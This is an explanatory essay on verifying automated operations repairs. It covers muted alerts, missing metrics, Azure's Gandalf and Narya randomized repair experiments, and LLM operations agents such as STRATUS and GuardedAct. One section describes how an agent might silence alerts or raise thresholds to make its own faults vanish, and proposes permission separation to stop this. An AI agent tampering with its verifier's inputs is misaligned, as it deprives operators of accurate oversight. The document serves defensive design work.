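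There seems to be no public incident report of deliberately muted alerts delaying a rollback. Such delays may be rare, or companies may rarely mention them, so the timeline shows a risk of unknown frequency. In the closest cases, the alerts were missing or people neglected them.

In 2015, a Wikimedia engineer watched a monitor to see whether a change needed a rollback, but the monitor didn't report the error. The engineer wrote on the mailing list Wikitech-l (2015) that this and one other mistake made the outage last nine minutes instead of two or three. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Detect high server load earlier* describes a 2018 incident in which the load on database copies jumped within minutes of a settings change, but the response began almost three hours later.

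RNZ (2025) reported that a network upgrade at the Australian telecom company Optus in September 2025 shut down equipment without redirecting calls, including emergency calls. The operations center received early alerts but gave them only cursory attention, according to the independent review quoted by the Geraldton Guardian. Optus and its contractor Nokia took about 13 hours to learn of the problem. A verifier that placed test calls after the upgrade might have found it much sooner.

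### Missing data is not a pass

Sometimes the metric itself disappears. Checkly, a company that tests customers' websites, released faulty code at 15:44, and the programs that run its browser tests stopped publishing results. Nolet explains in *Post mortem* that Checkly had no alarm for missing results and that browser tests were too small a share of all results to set off its other alarms. The alarm came at 20:32, almost five hours after the release. Fixing the problem then took ten minutes.

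CloudWatch users choose how an alarm treats missing readings. If the five latest readings are all missing, the alarm can go to OK, go to ALARM, keep its previous state or, by default, report insufficient data. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data* suggests counting missing readings as bad for a rollback alarm on a metric that should always report. It recommends counting them as good for a metric that reports only errors.

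Even the strict setting reacts slowly, because an alarm that needs three readings looks back at up to five when some are missing. If the oldest is good and the next four are missing, the alarm stays at OK. With a reading every five minutes, a server could send no readings for 20 minutes before the alarm went off. When one CloudWatch query monitors many servers separately, a server that drops out of the results counts as OK whatever the setting. The alarm for the whole service could then return to OK because the only failing server had stopped reporting.

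SageMaker, Amazon's service for running machine-learning models, rolls back an update if an alarm the user has chosen goes off during a set period. But AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* warns that automatic rollback doesn't work if the user hasn't set up any alarms.

The two sample alarms on the same page treat missing data as good, although error rates and latency should be available whenever the service receives requests. One alarm goes off when the average of an error metric exceeds 1. If the metric records 1 for a failed request and 0 for a successful one, its average can't exceed 1, so the alarm can never go off. Operators can find such mistakes by deliberately causing errors in a test system and checking that the rollback starts.

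The verifier should treat missing data as unknown, keep watching and look for the reason. If it counted every gap as harm, it would undo a good change because of a brief fault in the collection program. Counts from outside the changed server can help. If the load balancer sent the server 600 requests in the last minute and the server reported none, either the server or the collection program has failed. If the load balancer sent none, there was no traffic to report.

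The same counts show how much the missing data matters. Suppose the load balancer sent 600 requests and the server reported 560 results, including 6 failures. If the 40 missing requests all succeeded, the failure rate is 1%. If they all failed, it is 46/600, or 7.7%. A limit of 1.5% falls between these rates, so the verifier can't reach a verdict. If only two results were missing, the range would be 1.0% to 1.3%, and the missing data alone would no longer prevent a pass.

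The verifier also needs a deadline, after which it undoes the change or calls a person. AWS's *AlarmConfiguration* explains that CodeDeploy, Amazon's software deployment service, stops a deployment by default if it can't find out the state of the alarms.

### Keeping the agent away from the verifier's inputs

An agent can hide its own mistakes without bad intentions. If its task is to clear an alert, silencing the alert or raising its threshold may look like a quick solution. The verifier should therefore read the metrics through a separate account, and the agent shouldn't have permission to change anything the verdict depends on, including the thresholds, the exclusions, the choice of control group and the program that collects the data.

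Existing permissions can enforce part of this separation. Creating a CloudWatch mute rule requires its own permission, according to AWS's *putAlarmMuteRule*, so operators can withhold that permission from the agent. Withholding it seems sensible, since one rule can mute up to 100 alarms. If planned work would wake engineers unnecessarily, the agent can ask another program to open a maintenance window. The window doesn't affect a verifier that reads the metrics directly.

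Security teams already treat new suppression rules as suspicious, because an attacker could use them to avoid detection. Elastic's *Azure Alert Suppression Rule Created or Modified* describes a check that flags each new or changed rule. It also recommends documenting temporary rules and giving them a time limit. Adding suppression rules to the change log would let engineers see which alerts were off when a fault began.

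Some interventions interrupt the verifier's data even when the agent has no access to it. For example, restarting a server may also restart the program that collects its metrics. The verifier should treat the gap as unknown and, where possible, use measurements from outside the server.

### Zero weights and overridden stops

The people who run a verifier can also hide faults from it. Azure's Gandalf system lets developers give each type of fault a weight from 0 to 100, with a default of 1. Li and colleagues describe how developers might lower the weight of time-outs to 0.01 for a service where time-outs are mostly noise, or raise the weight of a programming error to 10 because it strongly suggests a bad release.

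A weight of 0 removes a fault from the analysis. Developers can use it for reboots during an operating-system update, because every updated machine is supposed to reboot. But it also removes unexpected reboots. If 1,000 machines reboot as planned and 60 of them then crash and reboot again, the 60 extra reboots wouldn't count, though Gandalf could still detect the crashes through another signal.

Li and colleagues report that developers rarely use a weight of 0, partly because they don't want to miss real problems. Low weights are also somewhat risky, because time-outs can be the only sign of a real fault, as in one of the two control-plane faults that Gandalf missed.

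In another case, an Azure team was updating the service that handles customers' requests for computing resources when failures appeared in a different component. Gandalf stopped the rollout in the canary regions. From past experience, the team thought the failures were unrelated to its update, so the release manager had the stop lifted.

Gandalf stopped the rollout again in the next group of regions, for the same reason. This time the team investigated more thoroughly and confirmed that its update was at fault. By the time customers in those regions reported problems, a fix was already in place. The override did limited damage because it applied to only one stop. If the team had set the weight of that fault to 0 instead, Gandalf probably wouldn't have stopped the rollout again.

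### Exclusions that nobody removes

Permanent exclusions tend to accumulate. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion for the harmless program that causes them. The maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026.

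An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Of those that maintainers removed, about three-quarters were removed within the first year. Dhananjeyan and U suggest that alerts prompt maintainers to review a rule, so an exclusion removes the prompt to reconsider it.

The length of exclusions also did not differ significantly between rules that were the only protection against an attack technique and rules with backups. But only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

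An old exclusion may still be correct, since the harmless program may still be in use. Security rules shared by many organizations may also develop differently from one company's health checks. But there is some evidence of neglect in operations too. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where alert rules often stayed in force indefinitely because engineers were too busy with incidents to revise them.

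Giving every exclusion an end date would force somebody to reconsider it. Continuing to evaluate the excluded readings without sending notifications would also help. If an exclusion that used to hide five readings a week now hides 500, an engineer should find out why.

### Old alarms that block a fix

Relying on alarms can also stop a good change. Flagsmith runs a service that tells customers' applications which features to switch on. On 22 January 2026, one of its releases caused server errors for some customers. Its engineers deployed a fix, but the deployment failed in two of the eight regions. Flagsmith's *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong* (2026) explains that the alarms there were still on because of the previous version's errors, so CodeDeploy stopped the deployment and started a rollback. The engineers then spent about three hours working on the deployment by hand.

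The same thing can happen with SageMaker. One of its sample alarms combines errors from the old and new servers, and AWS warns that errors on the old servers can end the deployment. If the deployment is meant to fix those errors, they can stop it from finishing.

The next day, Flagsmith added an option to skip the canary for urgent fixes. This can save time, but it exposes all users to the fix at once, so somebody should still check the metrics afterwards. In February, the company introduced alarms that count only errors and delays from the version it is deploying.

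The first production release with these alarms also rolled back, because two functions that process requests in batches always took longer than the one-second limit. Newly started copies also set off the alarms because they answered their first requests slowly. Flagsmith raised the limits, but one limit doesn't suit every region, since the average response took about 82 milliseconds in Sydney and 314 in Seoul. Comparing the new version with freshly started copies of the old one in the same region would have avoided all three problems. The same comparison would work for an urgent fix, which has to fail less often than the broken version it replaces.

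### Noise and expected disturbances

The main objection to reading raw metrics is that operators suppressed the alerts for a reason. At the company Yu and colleagues studied, more than 70% of systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. Some systems raised tens of thousands a day without any failure. Scheduled restarts on one host set off a burst of alerts every night. A verifier that treated every such reading as harm would undo many good changes.

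The verifier only has to check whether the agreed metrics got worse than the control group's by more than the margin. A metric whose alert is always on because the threshold is too low will usually look the same in both groups, and a nightly restart that affects both groups will largely cancel out. The team can keep all its rules for suppressing notifications, because the verifier needs to notify someone only when a verdict requires a person.

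A control group doesn't correct for a disturbance that the intervention itself causes. For example, a restart interrupts requests on the restarted server but not on the others. Operators can declare the expected disturbance in advance, with a maximum size and a time limit. They might allow up to 5% of a server's requests to fail for 90 seconds after a restart, and its latency to be up to 50% higher for ten minutes while its cache fills. If 12% of requests fail in the first minute, or 3% are still failing after five minutes, the verifier counts that as harm.

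In the operating-system example, the declaration could allow one reboot per machine within an hour of the update. The 1,000 planned reboots would then be acceptable, while the 60 extra ones would count against the update. This is safer than giving all reboots a weight of 0.

Operators can use records of similar interventions to choose the limits. If 95% of earlier harmless restarts stayed within the limits, about 5% of future ones will probably exceed them and cause false alarms. The agent can state which intervention it plans, but operators should set the limits for each type. The agent shouldn't be able to extend them once it has started the intervention.

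Declarations should also expire automatically. AWS (2026) says it introduced CloudWatch mute rules partly to replace scripts that people could forget to reverse. By contrast, a ready-made suppression rule in Microsoft's *Azure Monitor Baseline Alerts* runs continuously once enabled, so someone has to remember to switch it off.

Small disturbances can still add up. An agent that restarts a service 40 times a day, with 90 seconds of permitted failures each time, could cause an hour of failures a day without exceeding a limit. Operators should therefore also restrict how often the agent can use this allowance.

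## Learning from many actions which kinds of repair work

An agent that restarts services 40 times a day gets 40 results a day, and together these can be enough to judge whether restarts help, even though a single result isn't. Suppose 30% of servers with a certain warning sign fail within a week without repair, and a repair lowers that to 20%. If an agent repairs one server and it keeps running, that is weak evidence that the repair helped, because 70% of unrepaired servers keep running too. If the agent repairs 500 servers and leaves 500 alone, about 100 of the repaired servers will fail, compared with about 150 of the others. The difference of 10 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 15.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

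Jeffrey He's *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* describes an Azure server that hosted virtual machines, the simulated computers that customers rent. One evening, Microsoft's software predicted that the server's disk would fail. It blocked new virtual machines from the server and moved nine others elsewhere while they kept running. The server failed the next evening, and the 15 virtual machines still on it had to reboot. The nine almost certainly avoided an interruption. But one case can't show whether a different repair would have spared some of the 15 a reboot, or whether the same repair is worthwhile on the next server, which might not fail.

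Each group needs about 290 servers to give an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 30% to 20%. An agent that sees five such servers a week would need more than two years to see enough of them.

### Sicker servers get stronger repairs

Records of past repairs look like a free source of large numbers. The trouble is that agents and engineers choose repairs for a reason, and usually save the stronger ones for the servers in the worst condition. In this invented example, an agent has treated 2,000 servers, and the table shows how many failed again within a week:

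| | Restarted | Reinstalled |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor fault** | 90 of 900 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| **Serious fault** | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| **All servers** | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | 365 of 1,000 (36.5%) |

Reinstalling works better than restarting for both kinds of fault, but its overall rate of repeat failures is more than twice as high because 90% of the reinstalled servers had serious faults. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, which *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) discusses as a problem with Azure's repair records. An agent that learned from the totals would restart every server, and 700 of the 2,000 would fail again, up from 515. If it reinstalled every server, 450 would fail again.

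The remedy is to compare the repairs within each row, as long as the log contains the severity of the fault. But the log often omits something that influenced the choice of repair. If the agent reinstalled a server because of an error message that nobody saved, two servers that look identical in the log may have been in very different condition. Regression to the mean can also bias the comparison in favor of the stronger repair.

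Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) studies how long Azure should wait for an unresponsive server to recover before rebooting it, which can take more than ten minutes. If Azure never waits longer than three minutes, its records can't show how many servers would have recovered in the fourth. For two months, Azure had always waited up to ten minutes, so the outcome of every shorter wait was known. Lécuyer and colleagues then used only the part of this data that a later, more selective policy would have recorded. Their estimate of how a new policy would perform was off by 9%, however much data they added, and made the policy look worse than it was. *CAPES* (Xing, Meng and colleagues) reports that the rules deciding where each virtual machine runs cause a similar distortion in estimates of power use.

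After a preventive repair, such as Azure moving work off a server, nobody can tell whether the server would have failed. A prediction model that learns from these cases as though they were all real failures is learning partly from its own false alarms. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?*, put the resulting loss of accuracy at about 9%. In their Azure data, a score that combines precision and recall fell from 78% to 57% over a few weekly rounds of retraining, although changes in the servers may explain some of the fall. Their correction, which treats each uncertain case as partly a failure and partly not, scored about five points higher than the best alternative.

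### Narya's random repairs

Microsoft avoided many of these problems by assigning repairs at random in Narya, a system it began using in Azure in June 2019. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system. Narya predicts which servers will fail soon, using 51 expert-written rules and a machine-learning model that forecasts seven days ahead. About one in five of its predictions is wrong.

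Before Narya, Azure treated every predicted failure the same way. It blocked new virtual machines from the server, moved the existing ones that it could move without stopping them, and waited seven days for customers to delete others. It then forced the rest to move, which interrupted them, and sent the server for repair. The forced move caused needless harm when the server was healthy, and the seven-day wait was too long when its disk was badly damaged.

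Narya runs a separate experiment for each kind of warning. One group of servers might get the old procedure, while another might get the same procedure without the forced move and then return to normal use. Other options include reloading the server's operating system while preserving the virtual machines' memory, or just making the server a less preferred place for new virtual machines. Many experiments also include a group in which Narya does nothing, to measure how many of the predicted failures happen without its intervention and how much harm they do. Azure still detects failures in this group and repairs the servers in the usual way.

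Within an experiment, Narya gives a server the same action every time it triggers the same warning, which may happen several times. If Narya left the server alone on Monday and moved its virtual machines on Thursday, the same bad disk would affect the results for both actions. To choose the action, Narya converts the server's identification number and the experiment's name into what is effectively a random number between 0 and 1, and each action has its own part of that range. Because the experiment's name is included, the server can get a different action in another experiment. Related experiments can then cover every combination of actions, as in a factorial design.

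The cost of an action is the number of interruptions to virtual machines during the observation window. This includes interruptions on the servers that received the moved virtual machines, so an action can't look good by shifting the trouble elsewhere. For results across Azure, Levy and colleagues use the annual interruption rate:

rate = interruptions / total running time in days × 365 × 100

If 1,000 virtual machines run for 30 days and have ten interruptions in total, the rate is about 12 interruptions a year per 100 virtual machines. The rate counts interruptions rather than total downtime because long outages had become rare in Azure, and even a short interruption can disrupt a game or force a database into a long recovery.

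### Why the window starts at the decision

Doing nothing takes effect immediately, while other actions may take days to begin. Suppose two servers get different actions on the same day, and an unrelated fault then hits both:

| Day | Server left alone | Server with a delayed repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Narya decides to do nothing | Narya decides on the repair |
| 2 | Unrelated fault interrupts 5 virtual machines | Unrelated fault interrupts 5 virtual machines |
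| 7 | No change | The repair begins |
| 10 | The window ends | The window ends |
| **Interruptions since the decision** | 5 | 5 |
| **Interruptions since the action** | 5 | 0 |

Counting from the action would credit the repair with preventing five interruptions that happened before it began. It could also leave out the repair's worst results. If the second server had broken down on day 3, the planned repair would never have started, and the breakdown wouldn't have counted against it. Narya therefore starts the window at the decision for every group.

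For the same reason, a server stays in its original group even if Narya skips the chosen action or later replaces it with a higher-priority one. Medical trials follow a similar rule, called intention to treat, which counts patients who never took the drug in the group assigned to it. This measures the effect of choosing a repair, including cases where the repair isn't carried out, which is the effect relevant to an agent's choice.

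### Comparing the groups

Narya compares the average number of interruptions per server with Welch's t-test, the test Azure SQL Database uses for its indexes. Suppose 400 servers left alone average 2.0 interruptions, with a standard deviation of 5, and 400 repaired servers average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 3. Then

t = (2.0 − 1.2) / √(5²/400 + 3²/400) = 2.7

which is significant at the 1% level. With three or more actions, Narya uses a related test for several groups and eliminates the significantly worse actions until one remains.

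The test assumes that interruptions per server follow a bell curve, which Levy and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. One crash can interrupt every virtual machine on a server. In April 2020, a chain of failures caused 106 interruptions on a single server in a group that Narya had left alone. In the example above, that server would raise its group's average by about 0.27 and roughly double the variance.

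An experiment ends when the difference becomes significant, so repeated checks will sometimes produce a false winner. This does little harm when the two repairs are equally good, but the measured savings will tend to be too high.

### What Narya achieved

In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old fixed procedure. If Narya had known the best of the tested actions for each warning from the start, the reduction would have been 35.4%. The 9.2-point gap arises largely because some servers have to get the worse action while an experiment is running.

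An experiment on an error that sometimes clears up without a repair shows this drawback. It compared the old procedure with the version that ends by returning the server to use. The new version reduced interruptions by only 25.2% during the experiment, because half the servers were still getting the old one, and by 50.3% once all the servers got it.

The experiments that reached a result took a median of 29.5 days, with a range of 12 to 140. Three were still running, and two never showed a significant difference. Levy and colleagues say this usually means the actions are about equally good, although a small experiment could also miss a useful difference.

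The longest experiment seems to have been one on disk controller errors. It had looked like an easy success, because in past records 85% of servers with this error failed within seven days. But Narya couldn't move most of the virtual machines, often because the disk was already in too bad a state. It took from July to December 2019 to establish a benefit of about 28%, which came mainly from keeping new virtual machines off the bad servers. The next experiment tested reloading the operating system, which had worked in a few offline tests. In production, it failed on all 51 servers where it was attempted, because they didn't pass the checks required beforehand.

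Narya's monthly savings were mostly between 20% and 40%, with a misleading jump in July 2020. A firmware update had caused one rule to flag many more servers, including healthy ones. The old procedure would have forced virtual machines off those servers for no reason, so Narya looked much better by comparison. Levy and colleagues assumed that engineers would have noticed and corrected the old procedure, so they adjusted the figure downwards. The same update fixed a driver problem that Narya had been good at handling, so its real savings fell in July and August. Any estimate of savings against a procedure no longer in use depends on this kind of guess about how people would have maintained it.

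### Shifting towards the better repair during the test

A fixed experiment with two actions gives the worse one to half the servers until the experiment ends. A bandit algorithm changes each action's share of the servers as results come in. Narya uses a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with a probability equal to the current probability that the action is the best one. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a way to balance using what is already known against learning more.

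For each action, Narya keeps a range of plausible values for the average number of interruptions per server. This range follows a gamma distribution, whose two parameters are

1 + total interruptions, and 1 + number of servers

When a new server needs a repair, Narya draws one random value from each action's distribution and picks the action with the lowest value. Suppose 20 servers given action A had 30 interruptions in total, and 20 given action B had 40. Narya would then choose A for about 88% of new servers. With five times as much data and the same averages, it would choose A for more than 99%.

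This formula counts each interruption as separate evidence, so a single crash that interrupts 17 virtual machines can shift the shares too far. Levy and colleagues added several safeguards.

Narya multiplies the weight of old results by 0.99 at each step. If a step is six hours, as in Levy and colleagues' simulations, a result keeps about 75% of its weight after a week and less than 3% after three months. This lets Narya adapt when the best action changes. For one kind of disk time-out, doing nothing looked slightly better at first, but from late March 2020 moving the virtual machines was consistently better. Narya switched to moving them, although nobody knew what had changed. Levy and colleagues estimate that the bandit caused between 3.7% and 13.9% fewer interruptions than sticking to either action.

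The full effect of an action also takes between 10 and 30 days to appear. In tests on past experiments, waiting for the whole window gave an average improvement of 8.5%, compared with 7.1% when Narya updated the shares using only the interruptions on the day an action finished. Early results favor actions whose harm comes later, such as returning a faulty server to use.

Finally, where conditions may change, Narya gives every action a minimum share, which is 10% if fewer than 100 servers are flagged a day and 5% if more are. It also needs a minimum number of results before it moves away from fixed shares. Without such limits, an action that did badly at first might never be tried again. In simulations of the disk controller experiment without safeguards, the bandit settled on a single action in 27% of runs. In 19% of those runs, it chose the worst action, reloading the operating system.

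Levy and colleagues estimate that using the bandit instead of fixed experiments in February and March 2020 would have reduced interruptions by a further 14.4%. They calculated this with inverse propensity scoring, which divides each result by the probability that the server would get the action it received.

The earlier table shows how this works. Suppose the agent had chosen at random, reinstalling 10% of the servers with minor faults and 90% of those with serious faults. Each of the 5 failures after a minor fault then counts as 10, and each of the 360 after a serious fault as 1.11. That makes 450 failures among all 2,000 servers, or 22.5%, which is the correct failure rate for reinstalling every server. The calculation uses only the probabilities, not the severity, so an agent should record the probability of every choice it makes. The estimate becomes noisy when an action is rare, since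 a single failure after an action with a 1% probability counts as 100.

### Why fixed shares are safer

Levy and colleagues consider fixed experiments safer than the bandit, partly because changing the share of servers each repair gets can bring back the confounding that random assignment was meant to remove. Suppose two repairs are equally good and there are 100 servers a week. In a calm first week, each server has one interruption on average, and each repair gets 50 servers. In the second week, a network fault raises the average to three, and the bandit happens to give repair A 90 servers. Over both weeks, A averages 2.3 interruptions and B averages 1.3. With equal shares in both weeks, each would average 2.0. Comparing the repairs within each week, or weighting the results by their assignment probabilities, would correct the error, but the simple gamma formula includes neither correction.

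A fixed experiment also lets engineers check more than one measure of harm before they adopt the winning action. The bandit reduces only the measure it is given, and Narya's didn't include everything that bothered customers, so Microsoft also monitored their support requests.

In simulations, the bandit settled on the better action after about 50 six-hour steps, or 12 days, while a fixed experiment took 31 days. It makes sense to start with fixed shares and switch to the bandit once the cost measure has proved reliable.

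### Learning without new experiments

Some systems' logs already contain random choices. *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems* uses these choices to evaluate new policies without deploying them. The method worked for repairing servers in Azure, but it worked much less well for distributing requests among servers and for caching. In those two cases, each choice affects the next. For example, sending a request to one server makes that server busier for the next request.

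Zhang and colleagues' system, Deoxys, learns from ordinary repair records. It chooses how to repair Azure servers that are already unhealthy, for example by rebooting the server or redeploying its virtual machines elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues object to choosing at random, and instead trained Deoxys on 20,218 past events.

Deoxys first uses what was known about each server to predict which action it would get and how long its virtual machines would be down. It then looks at the cases that differ from these predictions. If servers that unexpectedly got a redeployment also had unexpectedly short downtime, redeployment probably helped. A causal forest, a large collection of decision trees, makes this comparison separately for different kinds of server. The most informative cases in the invented table would be the 100 servers with serious faults that got only a restart.

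This still relies on the records containing whatever influenced both the choice of repair and the outcome. It also needs some variety in past choices, because if engineers had redeployed every server with a certain fault, there would be no reboots to compare with. Deoxys falls back on fixed rules when its estimate is too uncertain.

Deoxys could learn without new experiments, but Zhang and colleagues then tested the finished policy in a live experiment, which gave the best evidence that it had learned correctly. Compared with the old policy, Deoxys reduced average downtime by 53% and interruptions by 49.5%. The experiment also included small groups that always got a reboot or always got a redeployment. These groups are a useful check because a complicated policy can beat a poor old one and still be no better than a simple rule.

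### Azure's later system

Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, which builds on Narya, began operating in 2024. According to *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, it uses fixed experiments, ordinary bandits and contextual bandits, which take each server's characteristics into account. Narya learned separately for each kind of warning and hardware, so what it learned from one group of servers didn't help with another. A contextual bandit can learn from all the groups together, which should help most with rare faults.

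The new system blocks new virtual machines from a suspect server and moves the existing ones if it can. If it can't move one, it asks the customer to redeploy it, sometimes with a deadline. Once the server is empty, technicians get a diagnosis and often have a spare part ready. Ozturk and colleagues report that the system reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. They don't explain in their announcement what they compared to get this figure, so it can't be measured against Narya's 26.2%.

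### When it is acceptable to withhold a repair

The customers on a server that Narya leaves alone haven't agreed to be in an experiment, and some will suffer an interruption that a repair could have prevented. The main argument for experimenting anyway is that nobody knows beforehand which repair is best. Azure's engineers had tuned the old procedure for years, and it still interrupted customers on healthy servers.

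Suppose 100 servers a week need a repair, and the worse of two options causes 0.5 more interruptions per server than the better one. A four-week experiment with equal shares gives the worse option to 200 servers, which causes 100 extra interruptions. Choosing the wrong option without an experiment causes 2,600 extra interruptions over a year. If the experiment correctly identifies the better option, it is worth running unless the operators are already more than about 96% sure which option is better.

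That threshold would be the same if the worse option caused five more interruptions per server, because both harms being compared would be ten times larger. But the calculation considers only the total harm, and the customers given the worse option are harmed for knowledge that mostly benefits others. The larger the possible harm to any one of them, the harder this is to justify, even when the total favors an experiment.

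Doing nothing is easiest to defend when the failure is only predicted, the prediction is often wrong, and the usual repair is itself disruptive. It looks harder to defend in the experiment on disk controller errors, where 85% of the servers were expected to fail within a week and some were left alone for months, although the repair turned out to help much less than the engineers expected. Leaving a smaller share of the servers untreated would have exposed fewer customers, but the experiment would have taken even longer.

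If a server has already failed, operators can compare two reasonable repairs instead of withholding both. They can also vary the timing. Azure deliberately waited the full ten minutes in 35% of its decisions about unresponsive servers, which shows what every shorter wait would have achieved. The full wait adds a few minutes of downtime if a server doesn't recover and avoids a reboot if it does.

Operators should rule out actions they already know are harmful, as Narya does for certain faults, and stop the experiment early if harm reaches a set limit. They shouldn't randomize actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data, or experiment on a service that handles emergency calls. An experiment too small to reach a result is also hard to justify, because it exposes customers to the worse repair and teaches the operators very little. The agent that sees five suspect servers a week would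 do better to use a repair that has worked elsewhere and keep good records of the results.

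## How well AI operations agents check their own work

Narya chose each repair from a short list, and a program counted the interruptions that followed. Newer operations agents use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These agents can write almost any command, and many also report whether it worked.

### One reading after a restart

Azure SRE Agent, a commercial product, can run any Azure command-line command that its permissions allow, except deletions and commands for stored passwords and keys. Microsoft says the agent diagnoses a problem, picks an action, checks its permissions, acts or asks for approval, and then verifies that the fix worked.

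In Microsoft's example, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports high memory use on a web service. Memory is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30. There were no recent releases, and the agent has a record of a restart that resolved a similar problem in January. An engineer approves another restart, memory falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved.

But a restart clears memory regardless of what filled it, so the 42% reading shows little beyond the fact that the restart happened. If memory was also at about 42% at 1:30, it could be back at 94% shortly after 6:00. The January restart is weak evidence too, since a similar problem has returned. The agent may still remember the new restart as a second success. Zhao and colleagues warn that an agent can later retrieve an incorrect diagnosis and use it to support the same mistake.

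A sound verdict would need a criterion stated in advance, such as memory staying below 70% for the next six hours. It would also need a comparison with what would have happened without the action, a known error rate, and data that the agent can't alter. Microsoft doesn't mention a margin, control group or error rate in its description of the verification step. The memory reading comes from Azure's monitoring service, but an agent with broad permissions might be able to change the monitoring too.

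### STRATUS and the rule against making things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a research system with an explicit rule for undoing repairs. It has separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undo, and only the last two can change anything. The rule uses a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system and its severity. It then runs up to 20 commands and calculates the severity again. STRATUS keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes every command.

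In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity starts at 15, and the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair and severity returns to 15. In another example, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it drops to 9. STRATUS keeps that repair because it compares only the scores at the start and the end.

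Chen and colleagues prove that severity after any number of repairs is never higher than at the start, because each repair either leaves severity no higher than before or is undone. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly, and that no repair exceeds the limit on commands.

The guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between repairs, so customers still experience the severity of 30 until the undo finishes. The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it, but a memory leak keeps growing while the agents read logs, and unrelated alerts come and go. If a repair causes one new alert and an unrelated alert of equal weight clears during the same minutes, the score stays the same and STRATUS keeps the harmful repair. Comparison with a control group could have revealed the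 harm.

A repair that does nothing also passes, because it doesn't raise the score. STRATUS therefore runs three more checks before it stops working on an incident. The original alert must have cleared, users' requests must succeed, and the system's components must be healthy. Chen and colleagues call each check weak by itself and require all three to pass.

STRATUS saves the earlier state of everything it changes so that it can undo its changes, starting with the latest. It rejects commands it can't reverse or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. Some effects are harder to undo. Restoring a server's settings won't reverse a duplicate payment the server has sent, for example, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when an application has its own internal state or interacts with outside systems.

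### What the STRATUS benchmarks show

STRATUS, using GPT-4o, repaired 9 of 13 faults in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that deliberately introduces faults into small running cloud systems for agents to work on. The best rival repaired 6. If the two agents were equally good, STRATUS would still do at least this much better about 21% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that it was the better agent.

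The evidence for undo is stronger. STRATUS repaired 2 of the 13 faults when it could make only one attempt, and 3 when it could retry but had to continue from the state the failed attempt left. When it could undo the failed attempt before retrying, it repaired 9. The gap between 3 and 9 would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs leave the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair harder.

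On ITBench, a similar benchmark, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 faults (50%), compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. However, in eight of the problems, restarting the affected part of the system removed the introduced fault, and STRATUS passed by restarting the failing parts one by one. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not fix lasting faults such as a wrong setting or broken hardware.

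STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and could retry up to nine times. Each attempt is another chance for a useless repair to pass the final checks, the same problem as testing ten repairs at the 5% level. The success rates are also out of date because they come from models released in 2024, which current models far surpass, though a stronger model still benefits from being able to undo its mistakes.

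### Trying a repair in a sandbox

Some actions can't be undone, and even a reversible one can do damage before the agent undoes it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, which simulates each repair before running it. A language model proposes actions from a list of five kinds, such as restarting a service or restoring an old configuration. A sandbox, an isolated imitation of the system, replays the latest five minutes of measurements and simulates the action's effects for one minute.

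The simulation produces a blast radius, B, which measures how much of the system the action would harm. For each service up to three steps away in the chain of dependencies, GuardedAct multiplies its traffic by the share of the simulated minute in which it got clearly worse. It adds up the results and calculates

confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

where B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions under consideration, and r is how easily that kind of action can be undone. Restoring a configuration has an r of 0.9 and a restart 0.1. If the confidence is at least 0.6, GuardedAct runs the action. Otherwise it asks a person.

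Under this formula, the confidence for restoring a configuration is never below 0.9, because B can't exceed B_max. GuardedAct therefore always runs this action automatically, however much harm the simulation predicts. If a restart is the only candidate, B equals B_max and the confidence is 0.1, so the restart always goes to a person, even when the predicted harm is tiny. A fixed limit on B would avoid both problems.

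Cai and colleagues introduced five faults into a test application, a small social network, and repeated each one 100 times:

| | Model acts directly | Fixed rules | Five kinds of action, no sandbox | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trials that recovered** | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| **Healthy services harmed** | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| **Average recovery time** | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
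| **Actions sent to a person** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

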